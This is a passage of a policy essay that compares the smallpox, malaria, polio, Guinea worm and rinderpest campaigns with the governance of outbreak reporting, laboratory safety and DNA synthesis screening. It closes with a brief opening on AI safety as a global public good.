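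In most of tropical Africa the malaria campaign never got beyond pilot projects. David Smith and colleagues estimated in 2007 that the basic reproductive rate of malaria in 121 African populations ranged from about 1 to more than 3,000. Where the rate is 100, a campaign must prevent 99 percent of onward infections, compared with 80 percent for a disease with a rate of 5. If spraying there prevented only 95 percent, each case would still cause five more.

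In 1969 the World Health Assembly accepted that many countries could not eradicate malaria in the foreseeable future and recommended control there instead. The malaria campaign had more funding and more American leadership than the smallpox campaign, but it had no tool that worked in the hardest places. Funding and American leadership therefore cannot explain the smallpox result by themselves.

### Polio and infections that nobody sees

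The Assembly resolved in 1988 to eradicate polio by 2000. Polio was then endemic in 125 countries and paralysed an estimated 1,000 children a day. By 2003 it was endemic in only six countries and paralysed fewer than four children a day. Two of the three types of wild poliovirus have disappeared. Health workers last detected type 2 in 1999 and type 3 in 2012.

Every smallpox patient had a visible rash, but polio paralyses only about one infected person in 200. Most of the others never feel ill. If infections are independent, the chance that n of them cause no paralysis at all is

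(1 − 1/200)^n

Even after 600 polio infections, there is still a 5 percent chance that no one has been paralysed, so the virus can pass through hundreds of people before anyone notices it. In May 2004 Sudan discovered polio more than three years after its last reported case, even though its surveillance had met the programme's standards. Laboratory studies showed that one type of the virus had circulated undetected for more than three years and another for nearly five. Testing sewage can detect the virus sooner, but only in places where there is sewage to sample.

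The oral polio vaccine is cheap and easy to give, but a single dose often fails where other gut infections are common. In 2006 Nicholas Grassly and colleagues estimated that one dose of the vaccine India had been using protected about 9 percent of children in Uttar Pradesh against type 1, and about a fifth of children in most other states. If each dose protects a fraction e of the children who are still unprotected, then k doses protect

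1 − (1 − e)^k

To stop polio from spreading, about 83 percent of children must be immune. If each dose has a 20 percent chance of immunizing a child, reaching that level takes eight doses per child. If the chance is 9 percent, it takes 19, even if vaccinators reach every child every time. India solved the problem partly by switching to vaccines against only one or two types of poliovirus, which worked better per dose. Its last case of wild polio occurred in January 2011.

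The oral polio vaccine can also cause outbreaks. It contains live, weakened virus, which vaccinated children excrete and pass to others. This immunises some people whom vaccinators miss, but where many children are unprotected, the virus can keep spreading until it regains the ability to paralyse. In 2016 countries removed the type 2 component from the vaccine because wild type 2 no longer existed. Outbreaks of vaccine-derived type 2 then grew, and in 2020 they paralysed more than 1,000 people.

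For this reason, countries cannot simply stop vaccinating once wild polio is gone, as they did with smallpox. Many would have to use an injected vaccine, which contains no live virus but costs more. Sangrujee, Cáceres and Cochi calculated in 2004 that vaccination and outbreak response after certification would cost more than $20 billion over 15 years, whichever policy poor countries chose. Rich countries would spend $6.4 billion in every case, because the calculation assumed they would keep vaccinating.

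Most of the remaining savings from polio eradication go to countries that eliminated the disease long ago. Khan and Ehreth (2003) compared the cost of polio immunisation from 1970 to 2050 with the medical costs it avoids. The Americas had net savings of $51 billion and Europe $21 billion, but Africa had a net cost of $2.8 billion and South-East Asia $5.2 billion. These estimates leave out the value of preventing paralysis and rest on the overly optimistic assumption that vaccination could stop after 2010. Even so, by these estimates polio is closer than smallpox to Barrett's prisoner's dilemma, in which the last country would lose by eliminating the disease.

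### Places that vaccinators could not reach

In 2003 leaders in the northern Nigerian state of Kano suspended polio vaccination, claiming that the vaccine contained the AIDS virus and drugs that caused sterility. Many people already distrusted foreign medicine. In 1996 the American company Pfizer had tested an antibiotic in Kano on 200 children with meningitis, 11 of whom died.

The European Union then declined to pay for Nigeria's national campaign, expecting the money to be wasted. Polio spread to ten other African countries and to Saudi Arabia, Yemen and Indonesia. Kano resumed vaccination in 2004, after accepting vaccine made in Indonesia, a mainly Muslim country. Health workers had to run extra campaigns across an area with more than 300 million people. The least successful contributor was a state government, and Nigeria's federal government did not overrule it despite supporting eradication.

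The suspicion continued after the boycott ended. *The Fight To Save What Polio Eradication Built* (Adepoju, 2026) describes a household head in nearby Bauchi State who thought the vaccine might be a foreign attempt to reduce the local population. The vaccination team asked a respected Islamic leader from a neighbouring community to speak to him, and the man agreed after several days of discussion.

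In Pakistan, an outside power made polio eradication harder. In 2011 the CIA used a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in Abbottabad. Its real purpose was to obtain DNA from the house where the agency suspected Osama bin Laden was living. Newspapers revealed the ruse that July. In 2012 militant leaders in North Waziristan banned polio vaccination, citing both American spying and drone strikes, and in December gunmen killed nine polio workers within a few days.

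Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann later found that childhood vaccination fell most in districts where Islamist parties had the most support. Pakistan's polio cases rose from 58 in 2012 to 306 in 2014. The CIA's vaccination ruse cannot account for the whole increase, since militants had already opposed vaccination, but it gave them a true story to use in their propaganda. In 2014 the White House promised that the CIA would not use vaccination programmes again. The United States was one of the largest donors to polio eradication throughout, so a government can damage a shared programme while funding it.

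Afghanistan's problem is a ban on house-to-house vaccination, according to the 2026 action plan of the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the partnership of WHO, UNICEF and others that runs the campaign. Families must bring children to a vaccination site, and the plan aims for each site to serve at most five households. GPEI (2025) also lists as obstacles weak political commitment in the south and a ban on female community workers, who could help find young children at home. During the smallpox campaign in Ethiopia, WHO got past a reluctant health minister because the emperor overruled him, but the Afghan restrictions come from the country's rulers, and WHO has nobody above them to appeal to.

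### Polio in late 2026

Wild polio is now endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Afghanistan had 42 confirmed cases for 2026 by 23 October, twice its total for all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Pakistan had 10 by late November, eight of them in the north-western province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026* (2026). Together, the two countries had at least 52 cases, compared with a low of six worldwide in 2021.

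Afghan officials attribute their country's increase to refugees returning from Pakistan. Returning families probably do carry the virus, but the ban on house-to-house vaccination can explain why it then spreads so easily, which their return cannot. Pakistan plans to vaccinate more than 45 million children in a campaign beginning on 12 December.

Both countries missed their June 2026 target for stopping transmission. GPEI had earlier moved its target for certifying the end of wild polio to 2027, and for vaccine-derived type 2 to 2029. Certification requires years of searching without finding the virus, so 2027 is no longer achievable for wild polio.

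The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's (GPEI) budget for the years to 2029 has grown from $4.8 billion to $6.9 billion, according to Health Policy Watch's *Polio Eradication Imperiled by $2.3 Billion Funding Gap*. By October 2025 GPEI had reduced its funding gap to $1.7 billion, but its 2026 budget of $786 million was 30 percent smaller than planned. Reuters' *Ending polio still possible, health officials say, as funding cut by 30%* (2025) attributes the shortfall largely to aid cuts by wealthy governments, led by the United States. Britain has since decided to end its direct funding, as Levin reported in *World Polio Day* (2026).

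The polio campaign still has far more money than the smallpox campaign ever had. Adjusted for a roughly sevenfold rise in prices, the smallpox campaign would cost about $2 billion today, less than three years of the reduced polio budget. Funding for Afghanistan and Pakistan has been cut by 18 percent, which is less than the overall reduction, and more money would not lift the Afghan ban.

### Guinea worm without a vaccine

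Guinea worm disease has no vaccine or medicine. People catch it by drinking water that contains tiny crustaceans infected with the worm's larvae. About a year later a worm up to a metre long emerges through a painful blister, usually on the leg or foot. If the patient cools the wound in a pond, the worm releases new larvae. Health workers break the cycle by giving people cloth filters, keeping patients out of the water and treating ponds with a chemical that kills the crustaceans.

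These simple measures have prevented nearly all human cases. In 1986, when The Carter Center, the charity founded by former US President Jimmy Carter, took the lead, about 3.5 million people a year caught the disease in 21 countries. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) reports 15 human cases in 2024 and 10 in 2025, with four each in Chad and Ethiopia and two in South Sudan. The 2025 figure was provisional in January, but CIDRAP's *WHO highlights major progress as 63 nations report eliminating at least 1* repeated it in coverage of a later WHO report.

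The emerging worm is hard to mistake, so surveillance can work much as it did for smallpox. Endemic countries pay cash rewards for reports, and in 2025 they investigated more than a million rumours, nearly all within 24 hours. The campaign has also negotiated access to war zones. In 1995 Carter persuaded both sides in Sudan's civil war to accept a ceasefire, which lasted almost six months and allowed health workers to hand out filters.

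Rich countries have little direct interest in the result, because the disease occurs only in poor rural areas of the tropics. The campaign has therefore depended on charity and development aid. In a 1997 cost-benefit study, Kim, Tandon and Ruiz-Tiben concluded that elimination in Sudan, which they expected to be the last endemic country, would be worthwhile only if it took less than five years. They did not count the benefit to every other country of removing the last source of infection.

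The Assembly set 1995 as its target date, and the campaign is now more than thirty years late. War caused some of the delay. A more lasting obstacle appeared in 2012, when health workers in Chad recognised that dogs were carrying the same worm. Six countries reported a total of 683 infected animals in 2025:

| Country | Human cases, 2025 | Infected animals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cameroon | 0 | 445 |
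| Chad | 4 | 147 |
| Angola | 0 | 70 |
| Mali | 0 | 17 |
| South Sudan | 2 | 3 |
| Ethiopia | 4 | 1 |

Chad cut Guinea worm infections in domestic animals by 47 percent in a year, but increases in Cameroon and Angola more than cancelled this out. WHO will not certify a country until both its people and its animals are free of the worm. Two thirds of the known animal infections are now in Cameroon, which had no human cases in 2024 or 2025, so its government must pay to remove a disease that no longer harms its people.

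### Rinderpest, the second eradication

Rinderpest was a viral disease of cattle and buffalo that could kill 90% of a herd with no immunity. After it reached eastern Africa in the late 1880s, it killed most of the region's cattle and contributed to a famine in Ethiopia. The last known outbreak was among wild buffalo in Kenya in 2001, and in 2011 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health declared the disease eradicated.

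Rinderpest resembled smallpox in important ways. Infected animals did not become long-term carriers, and one dose of a vaccine that Walter Plowright and his colleagues developed in Kenya around 1960 protected an animal for life. Jeffrey Mariner and colleagues later estimated a basic reproductive rate of 4.4 in southern Sudan, within the range for smallpox. Rinderpest also infected wild animals, but it could not survive in them for long without cattle. After vaccinators protected the cattle around the Serengeti, the virus disappeared from the wildebeest too.

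An earlier campaign had failed with the same vaccine. From 1962 to 1976 African governments and foreign donors vaccinated cattle in 22 countries and came close to eliminating the disease. Governments then cut back vaccination and surveillance while the virus survived in a few remote areas, and in the early 1980s it spread across the continent again.

The later campaign improved both the vaccine and the way people used it. Around 1990 Mariner developed a version that lasted about a month without refrigeration. Organisers trained herders to vaccinate cattle in places that government vets could not reach, including parts of southern Sudan during the civil war. They also concentrated on the areas where the virus persisted, instead of vaccinating every herd every year.

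Cattle vaccinated against rinderpest had the same antibodies as cattle that had recovered from it, so a country had to stop vaccinating before it could prove that it was free of the disease. Investigators then tested young animals born after vaccination stopped, because antibodies in them would be a sign of infection. Governments had a commercial reason to do this, since proof of freedom from rinderpest helped their countries export livestock. Cattle owners had a more direct reason to cooperate, because the disease could ruin them.

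### Comparing the campaigns

| Condition | Smallpox | Malaria | Polio | Guinea worm | Rinderpest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Each state gains | Yes | Partly: little at stake for rich countries | Partly: vaccination must continue | Partly: small gain for the last countries | Yes |
| 2. Cheap tool works everywhere | Yes | No | Partly: many doses needed | Partly: works better in people than in animals | Yes, after 1990 |
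| 3. Outside money and skill | Yes | Yes | Yes, but falling | Yes, on a small scale | Yes |
| 4. Success is visible | Yes | Partly: needs blood tests | Partly: most infections are silent | Partly: animals are hard to watch | Yes |
| 5. Rivals accept a common body | Yes | Partly: an American-led project | Yes, despite the CIA's ruse | Little rivalry | Little rivalry |
| 6. All territory within reach | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes |
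| 7. Finite task, lasting result | Yes | No | Partly | In doubt | Yes |
| Outcome | Eradicated | Abandoned in 1969 | Unfinished | Unfinished | Eradicated |

All five campaigns had outside money and skill, so these cannot explain why two succeeded and three did not. They may still be necessary, since no campaign tried to do without them. Superpower rivalry hardly tested the fifth condition except in the smallpox and malaria campaigns, because most of the work on the other three diseases came after the Cold War.

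The remaining five conditions held fully only for smallpox and rinderpest. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the five are closely related and the comparison cannot separate their effects. For example, a vaccine that works in one dose is also easier to take into a war zone, and an obvious rash makes it easier both to target the vaccine and to prove eradication. Anyone who fills in such a table also knows which campaigns succeeded, and may be tempted to rate their conditions more generously.

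With only five campaigns, even a condition that perfectly matches success could do so by chance. Suppose a condition has nothing to do with success and holds in two of the five campaigns. The chance that these are the two successful ones is one in ten. With seven such independent conditions, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52 percent.

These campaigns are more useful for ruling out simple explanations of success than for establishing what success requires. Malaria and polio show that money and near-universal endorsement are not enough. The Guinea worm campaign has prevented almost all human cases without a vaccine, and if it eradicates the disease, a vaccine will no longer look like a requirement for eradication.

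### Was smallpox simply the easiest target?

One objection to drawing political lessons from smallpox is that the campaign succeeded mainly because of the disease's biology. The campaign's leaders made a version of this argument. The official history cautions that smallpox was unique among candidates for eradication, and in 1982 Donald Henderson saw no other disease as a suitable target. The record since then largely supports him. An earlier campaign had failed because of hidden hosts. The Rockefeller Foundation set out to eradicate yellow fever in 1915, but by 1932 it was clear that the virus survived in wild animals and could return from them.

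The eradication of rinderpest weakens the claim that smallpox was unique, but it supports the claim that biology matters, because the two diseases were biologically similar. No amount of international cooperation could have made DDT work against resistant mosquitoes in the malaria campaign, or made every polio infection as easy to spot as smallpox, which caused a visible rash.

However, biology cannot explain when eradication happened. The smallpox virus was the same in 1959 as in 1967, and freeze-dried vaccine already existed, but eradication did not happen until the campaign had an adequate budget, better methods and access to Ethiopia and Somalia. Rinderpest had an effective vaccine for about forty years before it disappeared, and it returned across Africa when governments relaxed their efforts against it.

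Biology also affects how much political cooperation a campaign needs. A smallpox team could sometimes break a chain of infection in one short visit to a district. Polio vaccinators have to return many times to reach nearly every young child, so a local ban or a few months of fighting sets their campaign back much more.

Comparing countries that have fought the same disease makes the effect of politics easier to see. In northern India, crowding, poor sanitation and weak immune responses to the vaccine made polio exceptionally hard to stop, and many experts expected India to be the last endemic country. The Indian government paid for most of the country's campaign and repeatedly sent vaccinators to every house. India has had no wild polio since 2011. The virus persists in southern Afghanistan, where vaccinators are not allowed to go from house to house, and in parts of Pakistan's Khyber Pakhtunkhwa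 province that they cannot safely enter.

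## Which conditions recur for biological risks

Eradication campaigns deal with diseases that are already spreading. Governments also have to prepare for pathogens that are not yet spreading, including viruses that could pass from animals to people, escape from a laboratory or be built on purpose. Protection depends on many countries doing at least three things: detecting and reporting new outbreaks, keeping dangerous laboratory work safe, and screening orders for synthetic genes.

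### Reporting new outbreaks

Outbreak reporting most closely resembles smallpox eradication. The International Health Regulations, which WHO's members rewrote in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, bind almost every state. They require a government to tell WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency. If the country where an outbreak begins fails to notice it or keeps it secret, every other country loses time to respond.

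In any single emergency, the result depends on one country. Over many years, each country's surveillance adds to the overall protection, because nobody knows where the next outbreak will begin. If nine countries in ten have good surveillance, they will probably catch most outbreaks early, whereas eliminating smallpox in nine countries out of ten would not have eradicated it. Other countries can also detect an outbreak once travellers carry it abroad, although by then it is harder to stop.

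Poor countries often lack the laboratories and trained staff to detect a new disease. Countries that can detect one risk travel bans and lost business if they report it, as happened to South Africa in November 2021. Its scientists identified the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and the government reported it to WHO on 24 November. Within two days Britain had stopped flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours, and the United States soon barred most travellers from eight countries in the region. Tourism businesses reported nearly a billion rand, about $60 million, in bookings cancelled within 48 hours. Dutch laboratories then found omicron in samples taken before South Africa made its report. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at sequencing viruses.

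India suffered far larger losses in 1994, when a plague outbreak centred on the city of Surat killed fewer than 60 people. Several countries cancelled flights or blocked Indian goods, and estimates of the cost reach about $2 billion. Under the Regulations, governments must not restrict travel and trade more than necessary and must explain any serious restriction to WHO within 48 hours, but there is no penalty for breaking these rules.

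A simple model shows what a government has to weigh. Suppose that a report brings restrictions costing T and outside help worth H. A government that hides the outbreak avoids both unless someone discovers it, which happens with probability q. It then faces the restrictions and a further loss L from a larger epidemic and damaged trust. Reporting is the better choice if

q ≥ (T − H) / (T + L)

With T = 10, H = 2 and L = 4, the government should report if it thinks the chance of discovery is at least 57 percent. If the help is worth 6 instead of 2, the required chance falls to 29 percent. If the help is still worth 2 but restrictions cost 5 instead of 10, it falls to 33 percent.

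A hidden outbreak is more likely to be discovered now than when Iran and Somalia hid their smallpox cases. The 2005 Regulations let WHO act on unofficial reports and ask a government to verify them, and laboratories abroad can sequence viruses from infected travellers. There has been much less progress in limiting restrictions on countries that report outbreaks or in rewarding their governments for reporting.

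Surveillance is also harder to fund because it never ends, so countries never get the savings that follow eradication. In 2022 WHO and the World Bank estimated that preparing for pandemics would require an additional $10.5 billion a year in international funding. At a discount rate of 3 percent, paying that amount forever is equivalent to spending $350 billion today.

Spending $10.5 billion a year could still be a good investment. The International Monetary Fund put the output lost to COVID-19 through 2024 at $13.8 trillion, so the spending would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by only about 0.08 percentage points. But finance ministries cannot observe the pandemics they prevent, whereas rich countries could see what smallpox eradication would save them because they were already paying every year to keep the disease out.

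### The Pandemic Agreement and its unfinished annex

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it will bind only the states that ratify it, and it will come into force only after 60 have done so. It says that it gives WHO no power to order travel bans, vaccination or lockdowns. WHO will therefore have about as little authority over governments as it had in 1967.

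Countries cannot yet sign the Agreement because they have not finished its annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their vaccines, medicines and tests available to WHO during a pandemic, and donate at least half of that. In the model, the annex would raise H, the reward for reporting.

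The dispute behind the annex is old. Early in 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 influenza virus after learning that an Australian company had used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians probably could not afford. *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in May 2026 developing countries insisted on contracts that would link access and benefits at the moment a pathogen was shared. The Assembly gave negotiators another year. Reuters' *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen-sharing dispute* (2026) noted that this put the Agreement's starting date in doubt.

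In September governments were still discussing substantive questions, including what a country must do when it detects a pathogen, which laboratories and databases would take part, and how to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential", as Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO*. After two more weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, described considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex by May 2027* (2026) gives the Assembly of May 2027 as the new target.

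Amending the International Health Regulations was quicker, partly because states did not have to ratify the changes. The Assembly adopted the amendments in June 2024, and they took effect in September 2025. They create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a mechanism to help poor countries find money for surveillance. They add no penalty for governments that hide outbreaks or impose needless travel bans. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025.

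### Safety in laboratories

No treaty sets safety standards for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. WHO publishes a biosafety manual, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a standard for managing biological risks, but both are voluntary. In 2024 the World Health Assembly urged members to strengthen their national rules, but this does not bind them. The Global BioLabs project, run by researchers at King's College London and George Mason University, counted 51 laboratories operating at the highest level of containment in 2023, and 18 more planned or under construction.

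An accident in any of them could start an epidemic elsewhere, which makes laboratory safety look like a weakest-link task. In fact the risks add up. If each of 50 laboratories has a 0.2 percent chance of a serious escape each year, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.002)^50 ≈ 9.5 percent

If one careless laboratory has a 5 percent chance instead, the total rises to about 14 percent. The other 49 together still account for most of that risk, so improving only the worst laboratory would not be enough.

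A country has good reason to prevent laboratory accidents because its own people are usually the first victims. In 2004 two researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS. The resulting outbreak infected nine people and killed one researcher's mother. But careful work is slow and expensive, and a government that wants discoveries or prestige may accept more risk than its neighbours would like. Limiting the most dangerous experiments is a mutual-restraint good, because each country may gain scientifically from work that it would prefer others not to do.

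Lack of money explains only some of the danger, because many of the highest-containment laboratories are in rich countries. Poor countries often struggle to maintain equipment and train staff in the ordinary laboratories that receive samples during an outbreak, and foreign aid can help with that. To reduce the danger from high-containment laboratories, outsiders have relied on their own funding decisions. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered an end to American funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries that the administration judged to lack adequate oversight. Such research can make pathogens more transmissible or deadly.

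Outsiders can see a laboratory building from a satellite, but not whether the staff follow the rules. WHO inspects the two official smallpox stocks, but such inspections are rare. Outsiders may learn of an accident only if somebody falls ill, so a long period without reported accidents is much weaker evidence of safety than the absence of smallpox scars on children was of the end of the disease.

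### Screening orders for synthetic genes

Researchers can order custom DNA from commercial firms, or print short stretches with a machine in their own laboratory. To screen an order, a firm compares the sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, call the main weakness venue shopping, where a customer refused by one firm can try another.

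*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), by the American think tank IFP, argues that it is misleading to call this a weakest-link task, though it again looks like one. In IFP's model of a hostile customer, raising the share of firms that screen from 10 to 20 percent adds almost no protection. Protection improves rapidly above 50 or 60 percent, and IFP sets 80 percent as its target. A customer who does not know which firms screen risks drawing attention with every order, so screening can deter people as well as stop them.

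The argument depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose that 80 percent of firms screen, that those firms catch a dangerous order nine times in ten, and that the customer chooses firms at random. The first order then has a 28 percent chance of getting through. If refused customers can simply try again, up to five times in all, the chance that one order succeeds is

1 − (0.8 × 0.9)^5 ≈ 81 percent

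If the first refusal leads to an investigation that stops the customer, the figure remains 28 percent. Reporting suspicious orders therefore matters as much as refusing them. If the customer knows which firms do not screen, the average no longer matters, and the task becomes a weakest-link one after all.

IFP therefore wants governments to avoid publishing lists of firms that screen. Publicity about each country's progress helped the smallpox programme, but publicity about which firms screen would also inform attackers. Regulators can test firms confidentially, but a government deciding whether to rely on another country's firms may have little public evidence about them.

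### How many firms screen, and under what rules

Two estimates of screening coverage differ because one counts orders and the other counts suppliers. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, reports an expert estimate that 20 percent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers show publicly that they screen. Both can be true because large firms fill most orders and are more likely to screen, and some small firms may screen without saying so.

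Neither figure measures how well firms screen. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers sent hazardous material to a fictitious organisation. The 36 included 12 of 13 suppliers in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members had promised to screen. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* notes there is still no agreed way to verify that a firm's screening works.

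The United States took the largest step so far on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must now buy synthetic DNA and synthesis machines only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the suppliers, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

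The rules do not cover privately funded buyers, and a later president could withdraw them. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, cites objections from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University that the policy applies only inside the United States and that machines already in use could still be abused. Drew Endy of Stanford University, also quoted there, welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work.

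Elsewhere, most governments have proposed rules or issued advice:

| Jurisdiction | Position in late 2026 | Private buyers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Condition of federal research funding; full force in October 2027 | Not covered; bills before Congress would include them |
| European Union | Proposed law with fines of up to 5 percent of worldwide revenue; adoption expected in 2027 | Covered if it passes |
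| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 | Covered, without enforcement |
| New Zealand | Bill stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms | Covered if it passes |
| China | No national screening rule; some large firms screen voluntarily | Not covered |

Firms have little reason to screen unless a rule requires it. Screening costs money and delays orders, while everybody shares the benefit. IFP cites a British estimate that mandatory screening would bring society £3.50 for every £1 spent, but a firm that pays the £1 receives almost none of the return and may lose customers to a cheaper competitor. Firms therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, and many responsible ones have asked for mandatory screening to escape it. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter, published by FAI as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening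 and Recordkeeping* (2026), that called on Congress to make screening compulsory.

National governments can supply that compulsion, and they do not all have to act at once. According to IFP, the United States, China and the European Union have about 70 percent of the firms that make gene-length DNA. Rules in one large market can also reach foreign firms. American buyers account for 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases, and Mehta and Hopkins think American requirements could affect about half of all orders. They wrote before the new policy appeared, and its reach is probably smaller because it covers only federally funded buyers. There is some evidence that American rules can influence foreign firms in this way. IFP spoke to a German firm that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

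Countries without screening rules rarely oppose screening. Researchers in 15 African countries told interviewers that their suppliers did little or no screening, mainly because few governments had considered the subject. Free software can already compare sequences with known threats. Checking customers costs more, but a study that IFP cites found that AI assistance cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer. Zakaria and colleagues recommend starting with basic checks and adding stricter ones later, because demanding the most advanced methods from the start may keep out small suppliers that cannot meet the standard.

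Even full screening coverage would not be enough. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) report in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that advances in biotechnology and AI have already made some methods inadequate. They write for a foundation that funds a lot of work on screening, and they accept that screening may one day become less useful than they had hoped.

### The seven conditions applied

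| Condition | Outbreak reporting | Laboratory safety | Gene synthesis screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Each state gains | Partly: reporting can bring travel and trade bans | Mostly: accidents harm its own people first | Mostly, but firms bear the cost |
| 2. Cheap tool works everywhere | Partly: needs laboratories and staff | Partly: needs training and upkeep | Mostly: sequence checks are cheap |
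| 3. Outside money and skill | Yes, but too little | Little | Some, including free software |
| 4. Success is visible | Partly: silence may mean that nobody looked | Rarely | Only through tests and audits |
| 5. Rivals accept a common body | Less than before 2026 | No body with authority to inspect | Partly: American and Chinese firms share a consortium |
| 6. All territory within reach | Partly | Not secret laboratories | Partly: few countries have binding rules |
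| 7. Finite task, lasting result | No | No | No |

Outbreak reporting has the most developed institutions, but they have recently lost their largest contributor.

### Money and great-power support since 1967

President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO on 20 January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The country had given WHO about $1.28 billion in 2022 and 2023, more than any other government, and it left without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025. WHO reduced its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and set out to cut more than 2,000 posts. The remaining members agreed to raise their assessed contributions by 20 percent, and China promised $500 million over five years.

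Even after the cuts, WHO is richer than it was when the Intensified Programme began. Its budget of $51.5 million for 1967 would be worth about $500 million today, less than a quarter of what it now plans to spend each year. But donors now give most of the money voluntarily, often for purposes they choose. In 1967 almost all of the regular budget came from dues.

The American withdrawal also showed that a majority in the Assembly can impose dues on a large contributor only while that contributor remains a member. The 1966 vote had not exposed this limit.

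In 2022 governments also created a source of money that the smallpox programme never had, the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank, which helps poorer countries with surveillance, laboratories and health workers. It began with about $2 billion in pledges and awarded $885 million to 75 countries in its first two rounds of grants. That is more than all the international aid for smallpox eradication, which would be worth about $700 million today, but it is small compared with the estimated need of $10.5 billion a year. When the fund asked for another $2 billion in 2024, donors at first pledged about half, and the largest pledge came from an American administration that left office three months later.

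Great-power support is weaker now than it was for smallpox, and money cannot fully replace it. The United States and the Soviet Union both worked through WHO on smallpox, but the United States now makes its own health agreements with individual countries, beginning with Kenya in December 2025. These agreements can pay for surveillance, but samples shared with the United States are not necessarily shared with everyone else. Russia abstained when a World Health Assembly committee voted on the Pandemic Agreement. Mehta and Hopkins write that mistrust between the United States and China discourages them from exchanging information about suspicious buyers of DNA.

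The American absence may not be permanent, since the Soviet Union also left WHO and later returned.

### Could money and technical help be enough?

These conditions probably recur for governments that want to detect outbreaks but cannot. Like most of the countries where smallpox was endemic in 1967, they are willing but lack skill and equipment, and they are likely to benefit at home, since a laboratory that can identify a new virus can also diagnose familiar diseases. More than 100 countries have invited foreign experts to assess their ability to handle outbreaks, which suggests that many governments will accept outside scrutiny if help may follow.

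Donors can also offset what countries lose by reporting an outbreak honestly, provided that they pay for the reporting itself. In 2017 the World Bank created an insurance scheme for poor countries hit by epidemics. Its insurance paid out only after an outbreak had lasted for weeks and killed a set number of people, so it did not reward countries for reporting one. For COVID-19 it released about $196 million in late April 2020, long after the money could have helped most. A payment on the day of a verified report would be closer to the cash rewards that uncovered hidden smallpox cases.

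Donors could give similar help to laboratories and DNA suppliers. One free screening tool is based in Switzerland, partly so that users will not associate it with any great power. WHO gave the smallpox programme the same advantage.

The analogy with smallpox fails for deliberate misuse. An attacker can look for the most careless supplier, whereas the smallpox virus could not seek out the districts where vaccination was poorest. Some people also want to cause harm. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons, failed, and then killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground. Neither payment nor assurances about what others were doing would have persuaded the cult to cooperate.

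Screening, however, does not need would-be attackers to cooperate. The firms and governments that must take part mostly want to prevent an attack, so money, free tools and national law can still get them to do so. Attackers take the place of the virus in the smallpox campaign, but unlike the virus, they can adapt. IFP notes that no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. This is reassuring, but it is also one reason firms see little need to screen.

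The analogy fails more completely when a government is the attacker. A state with a secret weapons programme can make its own DNA, exempt its laboratories from inspection and still sign the Biological Weapons Convention, as the Soviet Union did. Gronvall sees screening as one tool among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against both natural and deliberate epidemics. Developing a vaccine is a single-best-effort good, so one capable country could do it without the consent of the state that caused the epidemic.

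## Which conditions recur for AI risks

One country can develop a vaccine for everyone, but each country must decide for itself not to build a weapon. AI safety, the effort to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems, includes both kinds of task.

### What kind of public good is AI safety?

The research group AI Impacts (2016) applied Barrett's types of public good to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human intellectual ability. It classed the technical problem of making such a system safe as a single-best-effort good, and a second problem as one of mutual restraint. A government that controlled the first superintelligence could use it to benefit its own country or political allies, so every government capable of building one would have to refrain. Fear that a rival would not refrain could start a race in which governments also neglected the technical problem.

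AI Impacts assumed that governments would lead AI development, though it noted that companies were leading it at the time, as they still are. It called a world government a "silver bullet" that was unlikely to arrive soon enough.

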